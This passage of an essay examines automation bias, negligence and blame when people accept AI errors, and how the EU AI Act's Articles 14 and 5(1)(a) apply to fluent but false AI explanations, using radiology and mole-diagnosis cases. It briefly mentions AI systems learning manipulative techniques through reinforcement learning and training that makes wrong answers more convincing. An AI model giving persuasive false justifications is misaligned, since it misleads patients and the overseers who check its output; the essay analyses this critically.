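Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak automation bias, which means following a cue without checking it, can amount to negligence. A negligent person doesn't intend harm, but takes less care than is reasonable in the situation and so exposes others to an avoidable risk. A person is negligent only if they should have known better, given their role and the evidence available to them. On this account, errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, so whoever set the workload is responsible for them.

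A convincing explanation is a poor defence for a checker who accepted an AI's error. Organisations have people check AI output because some errors, including well-argued ones, don't look like errors. The checker is excused only if a careful colleague who had also looked at the other evidence would have accepted the answer.

People sometimes follow a system they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but still preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Physicians who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescribing system, may get a reputation as overprescribers and even risk their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count such deference as automation bias. Those who set the penalties bear much of the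 responsibility for it.

### Giving up one's own judgment

Strong automation bias, which means following a cue despite knowing evidence against it, raises a different moral objection. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a radiologist whose system labels a lung nodule benign. The radiologist recognizes two warning signs, the nodule's spiky edges and the patient's history of heavy smoking, and thinks the nodule needs further investigation, but discharges the patient because the system seems more authoritative.

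One complaint is that the radiologist acted against their own belief and so did not act autonomously. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this doesn't apply to a radiologist who is unsure and consistently regards the system as the better judge. But they argue that someone who keeps deferring after repeated errors, without trusting the system any less, may no longer be using their capacity to revise their beliefs.

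They also argue that people making high-stakes decisions owe those affected, such as the patient, a justification based on the facts of the case. Saying that the system is usually right isn't enough on its own, because that is a fact about the system. They consider an error made by deferring to the system in this way more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because the human was there to prevent it.

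This argument shows that deferring defeats the purpose of the radiologist's role, but not that patients are better off with someone in that role. If the system were far more accurate than any radiologist, many patients might prefer that the radiologist defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves accept that deferring can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on a task whose results they can't verify.

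Now suppose the system adds that the spiky edges come from an old scar, which has looked the same on scans for six years. This is false, but the radiologist finds it convincing and discharges the patient. The radiologist no longer acts against their own belief, and can justify the decision with what they take to be facts about the patient. The complaint that the radiologist gave up their judgment therefore fails, because they exercised it, but on false information.

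But the radiologist accepted the claim about the old scans without checking it. If those scans were in the file, the radiologist can again be called negligent, because opening them would have exposed the mistake. If there were no scans to open, the radiologist should have asked how the system could know about them. A false reason can thus change what the person did wrong, from surrendering their judgment to failing to check a premise. It removes the fault entirely only if the premise was plausible and the person could not have checked it.

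Explanations also make it easier to appear to have exercised judgment. A radiologist who copies the AI's explanation into the patient's notes has recorded reasons without necessarily having considered them. A hospital that wants evidence of independent judgment could ask the radiologist for an observation that isn't in the AI's text.

### Article 14 and awareness of automation bias

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "automation bias" in its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include systems that score exams, sort CVs or assess credit. AI in some products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

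*Article 14* requires developers to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations and interpret its output correctly. Developers must also enable these overseers to keep in mind that people may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, which the Article calls automation bias. This definition is looser than the 1996 one, so it plausibly covers an overseer who is convinced by a false explanation.

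Article 14 doesn't forbid such an explanation, though, and awareness offers little protection against it. Despite their training, the physicians in the Pakistani trial made more errors when the AI's advice was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which explaining why an automated aid might err even increased people's trust in it, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

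*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the provision for dividing responsibility unevenly between developers and deployers, and for neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. It also calls the awareness requirement hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a warning appears on the screen, but would find it much harder to establish whether the warning kept anyone aware of the bias. Deployers have separate duties under Article 26 to follow the developer's instructions and provide human oversight. They also control the workload, which often determines whether anyone checks the system's output.

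In *Human, all too human*, Carnat (2024) also warns against treating human oversight as a cure-all and argues for accountability at every stage from development to use. Carnat adds that purely technical fixes for false statements by language models may worsen overreliance. This is plausible, since people have less reason to check a system that rarely makes mistakes.

### Article 5(1)(a) and deceptive techniques

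Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, but the final text also includes manipulative and deceptive ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban in Article 5(1)(a) down into four conditions:

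1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

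All four must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

A wrong but fluently explained answer about a mole easily meets the condition about marketing or use. Whether the harm is significant depends on the mistake. A false diagnosis of melanoma may not qualify, because the guidelines treat short-lived, reversible effects as less likely to be significant. Calling a melanoma harmless is more likely to qualify, because the patient could die.

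The condition about techniques is harder to apply. The guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. No human has to intend the deception. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards them.

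However, the Commission says that a generative system that "incidentally presents false or misleading information" may not count as deceptive. This applies particularly if the developer has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor deployed for sensitive purposes such as health. A system made for diagnosing moles does not meet the last condition, which weakens the developer's defence but does not make every mistaken diagnosis a deceptive technique.

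The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, and a paragraph about a smooth border that the user can inspect looks much like ordinary argument. But they use EU consumer law as a model, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. A paragraph that correctly describes the smooth border but omits that some melanomas have smooth borders might mislead in this way.

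An isolated, sincere-looking mistake is probably outside the ban. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer would find it harder to call the errors incidental if its training had made wrong answers systematically more convincing, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, and the developer had done nothing to correct this. The Commission's guidelines are not binding (BioDiritto, *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, 2025), so a court could interpret the ban differently.

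### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 14 does not yet apply to any system.

| Provision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a), ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | From 2 December 2027 |
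| Article 14, for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |

Article 26 follows the same timetable as Article 14. For most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date, the rules will apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff about AI. Developers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

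Even when all the rules apply, they will not fully cover ordinary chatbots. A general chatbot that sometimes answers questions about moles is probably not high-risk, and a person asking at home isn't an overseer and has no duties as a deployer. The ban protects private users only against techniques that meet all four conditions, so a fluent, wrong explanation that nobody designed to deceive may break neither provision. The injured person may still have a claim under product-liability or other national law, which the ban does not affect.

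### A mole at home and a signed report

Suppose an app calls a melanoma harmless, adds a paragraph on the mole's even colour and smooth edge, and the user never sees a doctor. An old photograph on their phone would have shown that the mole had grown. Calling this automation bias puts the blame on the user for not opening the photograph. But someone with no medical training may not know that growth matters, and they have no professional duty to check. They also risked mainly their own health, while the negligence argument concerns risks to others.

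Calling an accepted error persuasion blames the developer. This is fair if the developer could foresee that users couldn't judge the paragraph, and still didn't have the app ask whether the mole had changed. It is less fair if the app stated how often it misses a melanoma and told people with a changing mole to see a doctor. In the earlier calculation, one of the 892 moles that a fairly accurate system labelled harmless was a melanoma, and someone may accept such an error without anyone being at fault.

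Suppose a dermatologist signs an AI-drafted report stating that a patient's mole has not changed since an earlier photograph. The photograph is in the patient's file and shows a mole half the size. If the dermatologist never opened it, "automation bias" describes the error, and the charge of negligence also fits because the patient relied on the signature. How convincing the draft was makes little difference, since checking that claim was part of the dermatologist's job.

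The clinic shares the blame if it allowed only thirty seconds per report, or if it required a written justification from doctors who disagreed with the AI but not from those who agreed. If nobody could have checked the photographs in the time available, the clinic deserves most of the blame. The developer is at fault if it knew the system described comparisons that the system had not made. One party's fault doesn't remove another's, so a doctor who had time to check the photographs still shares the blame even if the system was badly designed.

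If there was no earlier photograph and the draft did not mention one, the dermatologist could have examined the mole properly and still reasonably agreed that it was harmless. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know which files the dermatologist opened before signing, how much time the clinic allowed, and what the developer's tests had shown about false statements in its reports.
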